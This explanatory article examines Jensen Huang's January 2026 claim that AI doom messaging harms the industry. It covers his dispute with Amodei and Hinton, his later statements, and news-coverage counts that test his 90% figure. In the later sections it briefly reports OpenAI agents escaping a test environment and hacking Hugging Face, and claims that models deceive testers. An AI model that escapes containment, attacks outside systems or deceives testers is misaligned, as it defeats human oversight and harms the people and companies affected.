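# Jensen Huang's January 2026 claim that AI doom messaging harms the industry and society

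## What Huang said on No Priors

Jensen Huang is a co-founder and the chief executive of Nvidia, the American company whose processors do most of the computing behind modern artificial intelligence (AI). In an interview released by the technology podcast No Priors on 8 January 2026, he said that "doomer" accounts of AI, which predict that it will end in catastrophe, had done a lot of damage. He said that 90% of the messaging was gloomy and that it was scaring people away from investments that would make the technology safer. He also questioned the motives of the scientists and executives who take such warnings to governments. The technology press reported the remarks over the following days, mostly as a few quotations run together. In the full interview, which lasted an hour and a quarter, Huang's remarks were looser, and in places milder, than in these short versions.

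Huang studied electrical engineering at Oregon State University and Stanford, and worked for the chip makers LSI Logic and Advanced Micro Devices before founding Nvidia, according to the biography that accompanies Arm's *Tech Unheard*. Nvidia first sold graphics processors for video games, and AI developers later found that the same chips suited the arithmetic of neural networks. By January 2026, Nvidia had a market value of about $4.5 trillion, the highest in the world, according to Insider Gaming's *Nvidia CEO Says AI “Doomer Narrative” Is “Hurtful” To The Industry*.

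Sarah Guo and Elad Gil, the hosts of Conviction's *No Priors*, both invest in start-ups. Guo founded Conviction, a venture capital firm for AI companies, in 2022. Her investments include Harvey, Sierra, Cognition and Mistral, according to Upfront Summit's *Conviction in an AI-Native World*, and the first three came up in the interview as AI businesses that were doing well. Gil has invested in more than 40 companies that are now worth $1 billion or more each. When Huang asked why anyone would want regulation that suffocates start-ups, he was asking two people whose income depends on start-ups. Neither host asked him for evidence that doom messaging does damage, and nobody in the conversation spoke for the people he was criticising.

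The three of them exchanged greetings for Hanukkah, Christmas and the coming new year, so they must have recorded the interview in late December 2025. When Huang says "this year", he therefore means 2025, and the talk of slowing the industry down "two years ago" dates from around the end of 2023.

The fullest text of the conversation is a machine-made transcript of No Priors' *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the “AI Bubble” Narrative* (2026), which contains errors. In its first line, Gil thanks "Vincent" for joining the show. More seriously, the transcript omits the opening words of several turns and puts others at the end of the previous speaker's turn. It puts Huang's words "extremely hurtful, frankly", which became a headline, at the end of a remark by Gil. Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI* and Tom's Hardware's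 *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth* both quote Huang as saying them and include the start of his next sentence, which the transcript lacks.

### The remarks in order

Gil brought up pessimism first, when he turned to jobs a few minutes into the interview. He found it odd that the people trying hardest to push AI forward had often been the gloomiest about it, even before the technology worked well. "Why would you do both at once?" he asked. He added that this outlook had since taken over "some subset of media". Huang did not respond to the point about pessimists and talked about employment instead. He described the construction work that chip plants and data centres create, and he distinguished the tasks in a job from its purpose, with radiologists as his main example.

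The phrase "god AI" came up about 22 minutes in, during a discussion of open source. Huang uses "open source" for what specialists more strictly call open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Guo asked him to rebut the view that a single model does everything and that the United States must not give such a crown jewel away. Huang's answer began "I guess someday we will have God AI". *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'*, in PC Gamer, quotes those words, but the transcript omits them. He said the wait would probably be on "biblical scales", or galactic ones. By god AI he meant one system that understands human language, the "languages" of genomes, molecules, proteins and amino acids, and physics, "all supremely well". He did not think any company believed it was near such a system, and he saw no researcher with a reasonable ability to create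 one.

Reporters interpreted this in opposite ways. Tom's Hardware reported it as a claim that god AI is a myth, while Windows Central's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang says “God AI” could exist someday* treated it as one of the wildest predictions yet. Huang seems to have meant that such a system may be possible but is too remote to guide policy now.

His definition sets a very high bar. An AI could do great harm without mastering both protein chemistry and physics, so the remoteness of god AI does not by itself answer people who worry about a less complete system. Huang also argued that the idea of god AI leads to an absurd conclusion. If it were coming, he said, it would be smart enough to work around any policy, so governments would have no reason to make any. People who fear losing control of AI also expect a sufficiently capable system to get around the rules, but they conclude that governments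 should act before anyone builds it.

The best-known passage followed about two minutes later. Gil had just listed several positions he considered extreme: that nobody will be able to work again, that god AI will solve every problem, and that there should be no open source. Huang called this sort of thing extremely hurtful. He said that "we've done a lot of damage" with "very well respected people" who had painted a doomer narrative, which he also called an end-of-the-world narrative and a science fiction narrative. He said it was not helpful to people, the industry, society or governments. Because he said "we," he seems to have been describing damage that the AI world had done to itself, not damage by outsiders, but a pronoun in unscripted speech is weak evidence.

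"Doomer" is a slang word, usually dismissive, for someone who warns that AI may cause catastrophe. Many of the people it describes are concerned with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Doom messaging means public statements that AI may bring extinction, loss of control or social collapse. A forecast that AI will eliminate many jobs is a separate claim, which can be right or wrong independently of the others. Huang tends to treat the two as one. The January evidence for this is indirect, since Gil's list of extremes included the end of work and Huang's "extremely hurtful" was a reply to the whole list. Tom's Guide's *'People have painted a doomer narrative'* took him to be talking mainly about unemployment. He was clearer in April, in an interview covered in The National's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang blames CEOs with 'God complex'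 for AI stigma* (2026), when he called the insistence that AI will severely disrupt labour "counter-productive, and in fact hurtful".

Huang then said that many people in government are not comfortable with the technology, and that one has to ask about the intentions of the "PhDs of this and CEOs of that" who describe a dystopian future to them. TechSpot noted that he named nobody, though its reporter thought he had Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, in mind. PC Gamer and Gizmodo both quote him as also asking why these people talk to governments "to create regulations to suffocate startups". The transcript omits part of that question and attributes the rest to Gil, so a reader could easily think the host made the accusation.

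Gil then asked whether the goal was regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the firms it governs. Huang first said that he could not guess what they had in mind, but within a few sentences he called their intentions "clearly deeply conflicted" and not completely in society's best interest, because they were CEOs advocating for themselves. That reason does not apply to the PhDs, or at least not to those without a company to promote, and Huang said nothing further about them. It does apply to Huang, who had told the hosts a few minutes earlier that he spends a lot of time "educating policymakers". He would probably answer that he had objected to companies seeking regulation of *other* companies.

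Huang went directly from motives to safety, with an argument that most of the press coverage left out. He said the industry had solved grounding (tying a model's answers to verifiable facts) and reasoning because it had invested aggressively instead of slowing down. "The first part of safety is performance," he said. He compared AI to a car, which is safe in the first place because it works as advertised, and he treated the possibility that somebody might use it as a missile as a later concern. He also predicted that as AI becomes cheaper, millions of AIs will monitor any single one. Calling performance the "first part" of safety leaves room for other parts, though he spent little time on them.

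When the conversation moved to the cost of computing, Huang again spoke of scaring people, but his complaint here was about competition, not catastrophe. He said some of the talk about the enormous cost of AI was about "scaring everybody out of the market", so that only the leading companies would try to train the most advanced models.

He returned to doomers only in the chapter on energy, which runs from 54 minutes to just before the hour in the episode's chapter list. Guo had argued that AI's demand for electricity was driving investment in batteries and solar power. Huang agreed, saying that "doomer messages causes policy", which might affect the industry in some way, but that "there's nothing more powerful than demand". Because the subject was energy, he may have been thinking of warnings about the climate as much as warnings about AI. Either way, he ranked messaging below demand as an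 influence on the industry, shortly before saying that messaging was frightening investment away. Both statements can be true, but if demand is the stronger influence, the effect of messaging on investment is likely to be limited.

Gil repeated a friend's saying that doomers sound smart at dinner parties while optimists drive humanity forward. Huang replied that it was too simplistic to treat everything the doomers say as irrelevant, since "a lot of very sensible things are being said," and equally simplistic to treat optimists as naive. He wanted people to be mindful of the balance between the two, and then cited the 90% figure to illustrate how uneven it had become.

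Roughly half an hour therefore separates the "damage" passage from the 90% sentence, and the concession belongs with the latter. Readers of the news reports could not have known this. Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026), which excerpts a Business Insider article, puts the concession first, then the damage, the conflicted intentions, and the 90%. The quotations are accurate, but this order makes them look like one continuous argument that opens with the concession as a courtesy. Huang made the concession after the accusations, partly to qualify them.

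### The 90% sentence

Huang said that "When 90% of the messaging is all around the end of the world", or is pessimistic in some other way, "I think we're scaring people" out of spending money that would improve AI. He listed safety first among the improvements, followed by better functioning, higher productivity and greater value to society. A moment later he added security to these benefits.

Huang applied the 90% figure to "messaging" without saying whose, and he did not limit it to media coverage or academic work. Gil had mentioned the media some fifty minutes earlier. If anything, the messengers Huang had described were people with doctorates and chief executives in meetings with officials, and nobody keeps a count of what they say there. He cited no source and gave no period or country, and an Nvidia spokesperson declined to elaborate when Business Insider asked about the remarks. He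 also gave the number in a "when" clause, as something he took for granted, and may have meant no more than "nearly all". He uses percentages readily in conversation; earlier in the same interview he said that 100% of radiology applications now run on AI. Still, he chose a number and people have repeated it as one, so it is reasonable to ask whether it is close to correct. Any such count should include pessimism in general, because he did.

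The other common paraphrase, that doom talk deters investors, is too broad. Huang was describing investment that improves the technology, with safety as the first of several improvements. One Slashdot commenter took the broader reading and replied that about $200 billion had gone into AI the year before, which would be a good answer if Huang had said that money was staying out of AI. Çelebi (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams "doomsday" AI narratives*, errs in the other direction, reporting him as saying that pessimism discourages investment in "AI safety", a term that normally refers to research on preventing AI from causing harm. Huang was not talking about that field, or not only about it. On his account, money spent making a model more reliable is already spent on safety, as money spent on better brakes is. Windows Central's *NVIDIA CEO says the AI "doomer narrative" blocks investments*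 comes closer by referring to investments that could make AI safer, although "blocks" is stronger than anything Huang said.

It is also unclear who the frightened "people" are. They could be investors, or companies deciding whether to adopt AI. They could be officials too, since Huang ended the same answer by asking policymakers around the world to balance the two outlooks.

Huang's later statements were more explicit. In September 2026 he told CBS News that predictions of AI destroying humanity within a few years were irresponsible and not based on science (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, 2026). Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that he put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%. In January Huang could not guess what the people giving these warnings had in mind, but the title of Hong's article suggests he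 later decided they had ulterior motives. His January claim is more careful and more interesting to test.

### Five claims in one

Huang's argument runs together several claims that could turn out differently:

1. About 90% of the messaging about AI is doom or pessimism. This is a matter of counting, once one has decided which messages to count and whether a forecast of job losses belongs with a forecast of extinction.
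2. The messaging hurts people. Huang said that it was unhelpful to the public, the industry, society and governments, but he did not describe the injury. It might be fear, or bad policy, or a refusal to use something beneficial.
3. It scares people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. Growth in total spending on AI does not refute this, because spending might have grown faster still, or gone to different things, without the warnings. Some sign that fear changed somebody's decision would be needed to support it.
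4. Faster progress makes AI safer. The investment claim depends on this one: if rapid development adds dangers faster than it removes them, then scaring some of the money away might do good. In the last minutes of the interview Huang said that advancing a technology quickly is among the best ways to keep people safe, and he pointed to anti-lock brakes and lane keeping in cars.
5. Those who take the warnings to governments are serving themselves, perhaps by holding back smaller competitors. Of the five this is the hardest to establish, since it concerns what people privately intend. It also has the least bearing on whether AI is dangerous. A chief executive may gain from a warning that happens to be true.

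## Whom Huang was criticising, and how they answered

TechSpot thought Huang meant Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, makes the Claude models, and Wccftech considered him the likely target. Neither outlet got this from Huang. The inference is worth checking because the charge of self-interest is much more plausible against some of the people warning about AI than against others.

The best evidence that Huang had Amodei in mind is that the podcast remarks closely follow what he had already said about Amodei by name. In the spring of 2025, Amodei forecast that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. At the VivaTech conference in Paris that June, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. He summarised Amodei's position as he understood it: AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build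 it, so expensive that nobody else should try, and so powerful that everyone will lose their jobs. Huang returned to all three points on No Priors, in his remarks on regulation, the cost of computing and jobs.

Nvidia had also made the accusation about regulation before, against Amodei. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, quotes a company spokesperson who answered Amodei's calls for regulation by warning against "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" and said such lobbying would make AI less safe. Huang made much the same argument in January without naming Amodei.

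Other details fit Amodei less well. Huang spoke of his targets in the plural, and not all of them were CEOs. He recalled that people had wanted to slow the industry down two years earlier, but Amodei had not signed the best-known appeal of that period, a March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. In the interview, Huang named only one prominent person who has warned about AI, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI. He mentioned him affectionately ("I love Jeff Hinton") while discussing radiology.

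Huang was probably thinking mainly of Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, when he talked about regulation. His complaint about doomer narratives seems to cover a larger group that includes Hinton. Hinton has no AI company to protect from start-ups, so even a good case that Amodei's warnings serve Anthropic would not weaken Hinton's.

### What the warners had said by January 2026

Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and by the end of 2024 he put the chance of it causing human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%. The forecast of his that Huang most likes to bring up is from 2016, when Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better than they could.

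Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs was his best-known statement by January 2026, but he had also warned of catastrophe. At an Axios event in September 2025, he gave a 25% chance that things would go really badly with AI, a broader category than extinction. His proposal for governments was fairly modest by comparison. Anthropic told Fortune that he had argued for a national transparency standard requiring developers, including Anthropic, to tell the public and policymakers what their models can do and what risks they carry.

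Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is harder to classify because his public position has changed. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023 he asked a US Senate committee for an agency that would license the most capable models, which comes close to what Huang accuses CEOs of doing. By 2025 he was telling senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. Hong reports that Altman has since returned to warnings much like Amodei's, but he did so after Huang spoke to No Priors.

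Two short public statements drew signatures from many of the people warning about AI. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Altman and Amodei all signed it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was both broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton signed it too, but Altman and Amodei did not.

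The 2023 statement supports part of Huang's description. Heads of leading AI companies signed a warning about human extinction, and some of them talked to governments about it. But the statement did not call for any particular law, let alone one aimed at start-ups. The 2025 statement did call for a prohibition, but the two chief executives who best fit Huang's description did not sign it.

Huang's phrase "end of the world narrative" also leaves out the probabilities. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% thinks survival is much more likely, and Amodei's 25% chance of things going really badly leaves a 75% chance that they don't. Some people do expect disaster as the normal result of building superintelligence, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. But they come from a small research institute,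 so accusing them of wanting to hold back competitors makes little sense.

### Amodei's replies

Amodei answered the Paris remarks on 30 July 2025, on the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's *Big Technology* podcast. Kantrowitz put to him the view, which he attributed to Huang among others, that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the industry. Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard", and Anthropic said he had never made such a claim. Huang's version reads like an inference from Amodei's warnings rather than a report of something he had said. Someone who builds AI despite believing it is dangerous invites that inference, but it does not follow, because he might think several companies could build AI safely under common rules. Amodei says he wants a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety.

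Amodei was just as angry at the word "doomer". According to Lichtenberg, he explained that his father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% within three or four years of his death. Amodei said this was why he feels the harm of delay as keenly as any optimist. He also called some doomers' arguments that nobody can build AI safely "nonsense". Nvidia responded to this interview with its statement about regulatory capture. Anthropic restated its support for export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips to China, which were the subject of a separate dispute between the two companies.

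Amodei's fullest statement, *The Adolescence of Technology*, came eighteen days after the podcast with Huang. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) dates it to 26 January 2026. The essay opens its advice on discussing AI risk with "Avoid doomerism". By doomerism Amodei means the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and more generally a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He says that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language that recalled religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

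Amodei accepts that doom messaging did damage, and he shares Huang's complaint about science fiction. Huang says the messaging frightens people away from investments that improve AI. Amodei argues instead that sensational warnings provoked a backlash and polarised the subject, and that governments then did too little about risks that had meanwhile come closer. He writes that by 2025 and 2026 AI opportunity, not AI risk, was driving many political decisions. If he is right, doomers had less influence over officials than Huang suggested.

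The rest of the essay would not reassure Huang. Amodei considers it possible that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could exist within one or two years. He describes five groups of danger, including AI systems that act against human wishes, terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, and governments that use it to seize total power. Yet he rejects the argument that training will inevitably produce a system that seeks power. He thinks it relies on hidden assumptions, above all that an AI single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, and he says that models have turned out to be psychologically much messier. His own argument makes fewer assumptions. He says that models already behave in strange and unwanted ways during tests, that some of this behaviour could become both persistent and destructive as they grow more capable, and that the danger can be real even if nobody knows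 exactly how this would happen. He thinks the odds of overcoming these dangers are good if people act decisively, and he regards stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, as untenable.

On jobs, he repeats his forecast and complains that people misread it. He says some critics overlooked its range of one to five years and thought he meant that AI was already displacing workers, which he agrees it probably was not. His argument about farming also answers the example of the radiologists. When machines take over most of a job, the people who do the rest become more productive, and their wages and perhaps even their numbers can rise. Employment falls steeply only when machines do nearly everything. By this reasoning, the number of radiologists should grow while AI reads the scans and doctors do the rest. Huang also expects growth, but because he thinks the purpose of the job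 will always outlast the task. The example therefore cannot show which of them is right about what happens once machines do nearly everything.

Amodei's use of "doomerism" annoyed people who worry more than he does. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Amodei was using the word as a slur and presenting himself as the sensible middle between two sides that are not equally at fault. Amodei is a doomer in the ordinary sense of the word, though not by his own definition. He and Huang disagree partly about this label, but also about how likely and how close the dangers are.

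### What Huang said later in 2026

Huang became blunter over the course of 2026, though not steadily, and he changed his explanation of why people issue these warnings.

In the spring the references to Anthropic became easier to recognise. *Jensen Huang LIVE*, an All-In podcast episode released by early April, has a chapter on refuting doomer narratives and on "Anthropic's comms mistakes", which is the show's wording and not necessarily Huang's. Later that month, in an interview with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, he said it was "ridiculous" to scare people into believing that AI would threaten humanity's existence, destroy democracy or eliminate half of entry-level jobs. Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*, notes that he again named nobody. But the figure for entry-level jobs was Amodei's, and the danger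 to democracy is a large part of Amodei's essay, so there is stronger reason than in January to think Huang meant him. Huang also now attributed the predictions to vanity rather than regulatory capture. He said that the people making them were trying to be helpful, and that CEOs "like me" can develop a God complex and think they know everything.

Huang was most generous in May, in a conversation with the CNBC presenter Becky Quick. In the transcript, Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI*, he credits those warning about AI with "good intentions", calls Anthropic "an incredible company" and says that he and "Dario" can disagree and remain civil. Some minutes earlier, Quick had asked whether everyone should have access to Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Huang answered that cheap open-source defences were the right response, and that "the doomers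 want to scare you" with talk of having the world's biggest weapon. In that context, "the doomers" almost certainly meant Anthropic or its admirers. In June, according to Fortune (2026), he agreed that AI needs some government regulation and safety standards.

In July, Huang again said that some companies hoped the government would create rules to their advantage, and he advised officials to consult more than "one or two" CEOs (Axios, *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, 2026). He now mentioned extinction and job losses separately but called both "complete nonsense". The job forecast he rejected was that AI would destroy half of American jobs. Amodei had forecast the loss of half of *entry-level white-collar* jobs, a much smaller number. The Business Insider article excerpted by Slashdot mentions Amodei's complaint that Huang distorted his views, and this is the kind of thing he had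 in mind.

In September President Donald Trump telephoned Huang while he was on stage at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, and called the fear of AI a hoax. Huang said that apocalyptic predictions were not grounded in science, but did not use the word "hoax" himself. He also reportedly advised companies to pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control. The date of this advice matters for judging whether he later changed his mind. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) gives August in its headline, but the article recounts the advice together with Trump's call. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) links to a 14 September Axios story about the call, and Trump's own post describing an AI takeover as a "HOAX" dates from the same month, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026). The advice therefore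 almost certainly dates from mid-September.

On 18 September, CBS News released the first excerpt of its interview with Huang, in which he said that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and that the industry should go as fast as it can. Dina reads this as Huang's position hardening over several weeks. The corrected dates show that the two remarks became public only about four days apart, and Huang seems more likely to have been answering two different questions than to have reversed himself. In the full interview, he qualified his remark about speed with "but not faster than we should" and said that concerns about AI safety are legitimate.

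Huang went further on motives than he had in January. He told CBS that the people spreading fear "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", but said he did not know what the reasons were. Hong writes that he meant Altman and Amodei, though Huang's quoted words do not name them. On No Priors, too, he had said he did not know the warners' motives before condemning them. In January he suspected them of wanting regulations that would suffocate start-ups, but in September he said they were "actually not asking for more laws" and wanted relief from existing ones, such as antitrust law, so that they could slow down together. A company could want both new rules for its rivals and an exemption for itself. But Huang kept the conclusion that his opponents were self-serving while changing what they were supposed to gain, so the conclusion probably rests on something other than evidence about their aims.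 Scribner mentions another of Huang's explanations, that some of the talk drums up business for the cybersecurity industry.

The harm he complained of changed too. In January he was concerned about investment in safer and more useful AI. In April he was worried about a shortage of software engineers, and in May about AI becoming so unpopular that Americans would not use it. In July he told Axios that scaring workers and companies away from AI was a greater danger than AI itself. By late September he was saying that alarmism could put young people off college and was reducing local support for the industry. Fear could have all these effects, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. By the autumn he had largely stopped making the claim about investment in public.

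Huang's views on safety later moved some way towards those of the people he was criticising. In September, he discussed an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports his comments to Ezra Klein, on a podcast The New York Times published on 23 September. Huang saw two engineering problems. Testers had failed to contain the agents, and nobody had properly told the software which ways of reaching its objective were off limits, which researchers call an alignment problem. He said that labs should not ship products they cannot control, and that if they had no way of containing their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He also supported outside safety auditors. In January he had talked about safety mostly as a matter of performance, but a press release of 28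 September, for an Nvidia product that monitors and restrains AI agents, quotes him as saying that AI's potential "will only be realized if we solve AI safety".

Many of the people warning about AI would agree with most of that, but Huang still criticised them. In the same conversation with Klein, he called their track record "literally horrible". He also described fears of an existential threat as a "distraction". Ruberry (2026) points out in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* that he did so while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning the United Nations about risks to humanity.

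### Ten per cent, a wild guess and zero

Klein asked Huang about Hinton's estimate that there is at least a 10% chance that AI will destroy society. Huang replied that the number was "not grounded on science", that coming from a scientist did not make it scientific, and that such predictions are hurtful. He said he would tell Hinton that it was irresponsible. In *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火*, a Chinese account of the interview, 董 reports that Huang said he loved Hinton but hated his predictions.

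The complaint about method is serious, although whether a prediction hurts has no bearing on whether it is true. Nobody can measure how often AI causes human extinction, because it has never happened, and no accepted model produces the 10%. Accounts also differ on which event is being predicted. Hinton's 2024 figure was for human extinction, Scribner gives 10% to 20% for societal collapse, and Quick told Huang in May that Hinton put the chance of human existence ending at 20% to 30%. A number from a Nobel laureate sounds like a finding, and many people who hear it will not hear how he arrived at it.

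Hinton conceded the point to CNN in August 2026, when, Scribner reports, he called estimates like his a "wild guess" because there is not enough evidence to calculate a precise probability. Those who warn about AI can best reply to Huang by accepting this and arguing that evidence too thin to support 10% is also too thin to support 0%. To take precautions, people need only a reason to think that the risk is not negligible. The reasons Amodei and others give concern what AI systems already do, such as deceiving testers and escaping from test environments, and Huang can dispute them without first refuting anyone's percentage.

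Taken literally, a probability of zero is a much stronger claim than 10%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the old odds by the strength of the new evidence. Odds of zero stay at zero whatever the evidence, so a person who sincerely held that estimate could never learn otherwise. Huang surely meant that the chance was too small to matter. He also tied it to the year 2030, which makes his claim easier to defend than the headlines suggested.

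That date matters when comparing Huang with Hinton, who was talking about thirty years. Suppose, for illustration, that Hinton's 10% comes from the same risk *h* in each year that humanity survives. Then (1 − *h*)³⁰ = 0.9, so *h* is about 0.35%, and the risk over the four years or so from September 2026 to the end of 2030 is about 1.4%. Starting from 20%, it is about 2.9%. Hinton has not said that the risk is even, and anyone who expects very capable AI soon would put more of it before 2030. But on these figures the two men are between one and three percentage points apart about 2030. They disagree mainly about the decades afterwards, for which Huang gave CBS no number. When Quick asked him in May whether there was no chance of AI ending human existence or Hinton just had the percentage wrong, Huang did not answer directly.

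Huang said that Hinton overlooks how many people are working to prevent a disaster. He claimed that for every person trying to make AI smarter, ten are keeping it "guardrailed and safe" and useful. This is a reasonable kind of argument, since people do respond to dangers and a forecast that ignores their response will be too gloomy. But Huang later undermined the figure by telling Klein that most AI labs put about 80% of their effort into capability, whereas Nvidia puts about 80% of its own into verification, or checking that a chip design works. The two claims do not measure quite the same thing, because the first includes everyone who works on making AI useful, but they point in opposite directions about where the industry's effort goes. The second supports those warning about AI. Huang expects the labs' balance to flip, but it had not done so when he spoke.

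Huang's other argument, that the doomers' track record is horrible, relies heavily on Hinton's forecast about radiologists. Hinton was wrong about their jobs, or at least much too early. By Huang's own account, Hinton was right about the software, which is now used throughout radiology, and his mistake was to move too quickly from what a machine can do to what would happen to people. That is a good reason to discount Hinton's confidence when he makes a similar leap about extinction. It would justify lowering a wild guess, but hardly to zero, because one failed forecast about employment is weak evidence about whether engineers will keep control of systems more capable than any they have built so far.

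Huang's advice that the labs shut down if they cannot contain their experiments also implies that loss of control is possible. His confidence seems to depend on the labs following that advice. Klein doubted that they could be trusted to police themselves, and cited a letter in which more than 1,300 lab employees said that competition keeps each company from slowing down on its own. Huang disagreed, saying that nobody was pushing the labs to ship untested products. If he is wrong about that, he loses the main reason for his low estimate.

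## Is 90% of the messaging about doom? Counts of news and research

Huang did not say whose messaging he meant. Researchers have counted news coverage more often than other kinds of messaging, using a method called content analysis. They choose a set of articles, write rules for sorting them, have people or software apply those rules to every article, and calculate the share in each category. In careful studies, two or more people first sort the same sample separately to see how often they agree.

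Most of the confusion comes from the choice of denominator. A figure of 7% for articles about existential risk could be a share of all articles that mention AI, or only of those that report some harm. The definition of doom matters just as much, so a fair test of Huang's figure has to use both a narrow definition and broader ones that include job loss and general pessimism.

### Existential risk in the news, 2022 to 2024

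The most useful count here comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). The researchers searched a global news database for 41 AI-related terms and obtained the text of 42,853 English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in 27 countries. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then identified 32,439 articles that described some effect of AI, good or bad. It found at least one harm in 16,312 of these and summarised each harm in a sentence. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries into categories by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

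Their category of existential risk includes human extinction, loss of control over AI, and AI that works against human interests. Worldwide, it appeared in 7.24% of the 16,312 articles that reported a harm. The share was 6.7% in North America and 9.0% in Europe. The worldwide figure is about 1,181 articles, or 2.8% of the 42,853 the researchers collected.

Job loss makes a bigger difference. "Economic risks" appeared in 25.3% of the articles that reported a harm. This category covers instability in financial markets as well as jobs, so the figure overstates coverage of unemployment. Some articles must also have mentioned both economic and existential risks, so adding the two percentages gives the highest possible total, shown in the middle row of this table.

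| What counts as doom | Share of all 42,853 articles | Share of the 32,439 describing any effect | Share of the 16,312 describing a harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 2.8% | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| Existential or economic risk, at most | 12.4% | 16.4% | 32.5% |
| Any harm at all | 38.1% | 50.3% | 100% |

Only one cell exceeds 90%, and it does so by definition, because it counts articles that describe a harm as a share of those same articles. The bottom row covers much more than the messaging Huang complained about. For example, it includes an article that praises a new chatbot but mentions a privacy problem in passing.

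The count has some weaknesses, but none is nearly large enough to close the gap. Checked against the researchers' own labels, GPT-4o found 95% of the existential risks, but a quarter of the summaries it labelled existential belonged in other categories. If it made errors at the same rate throughout, existential risks would make up closer to 6% than 7% of the articles reporting a harm. The instructions in the appendix also define existential threats as unequal access to AI, which looks like a line copied by mistake from the category above. GPT-4o's labels matched the human ones well enough to suggest that the model relied on the category's name rather than this definition.

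The search terms included "virtual reality" and "weapons system", so some of the 42,853 articles may hardly have been about AI, which would make the shares in the first column too low. The second column roughly corrects for this by dropping articles that describe no effect of AI, and the share for existential risk rises only from 2.8% to 3.6%. A more serious limit is that the researchers could read only about a quarter of the articles they identified, mostly because the rest were behind paywalls or had disappeared. Newspapers that charge for access may cover AI differently, but they would have to write about extinction many times as often for it to make up a large share of the coverage.

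Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of their articles about AI's harms compared with 6.8%. Among right-leaning outlets in Australia and New Zealand, the share was 23.1%, which was the highest Allaham and colleagues found for any group but still less than a quarter.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same team, reports a larger figure for a broader category. It covers six countries over the same period and sorts harms by a scheme developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the American sample, 20.0% of articles about harms fell under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", a category that includes both AI that could wipe out humanity and AI that works badly. Right-leaning outlets tended to write about the threat to humanity, and left-leaning outlets about poor performance, such as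 the weak guardrails on ChatGPT. A writer could therefore accurately describe largely similar coverage as 20% about dangerous AI or 2.8% about existential risk.

### The tone of coverage in 2025 and 2026

Those articles end in October 2024, and Huang was mainly describing 2025. The best match for that year is a count by CARMA, a company that monitors media coverage and sells communications advice. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* evaluated 12,000 articles from 500 leading outlets and judged 57% positive about AI, 13% negative, and the rest factual or balanced. Coverage of investment in AI, the subject Huang was worried about, was 69% positive.

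Coverage then became much more negative. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) reports CARMA's results for the first half of 2026, based on 6,006 articles from 500 outlets. Positive coverage had fallen to 47% and negative coverage had more than doubled, to 28%. Among mentions of AI's opportunities or risks, the share about risks rose from 28% in 2025 to 33% in early 2026. Some of the change could come from the sample, which grew from 37 national markets to 45. But Sanchis cites headlines about lawsuits, faked images, job losses, and the use of AI in war, which suggest that most of the change was real.

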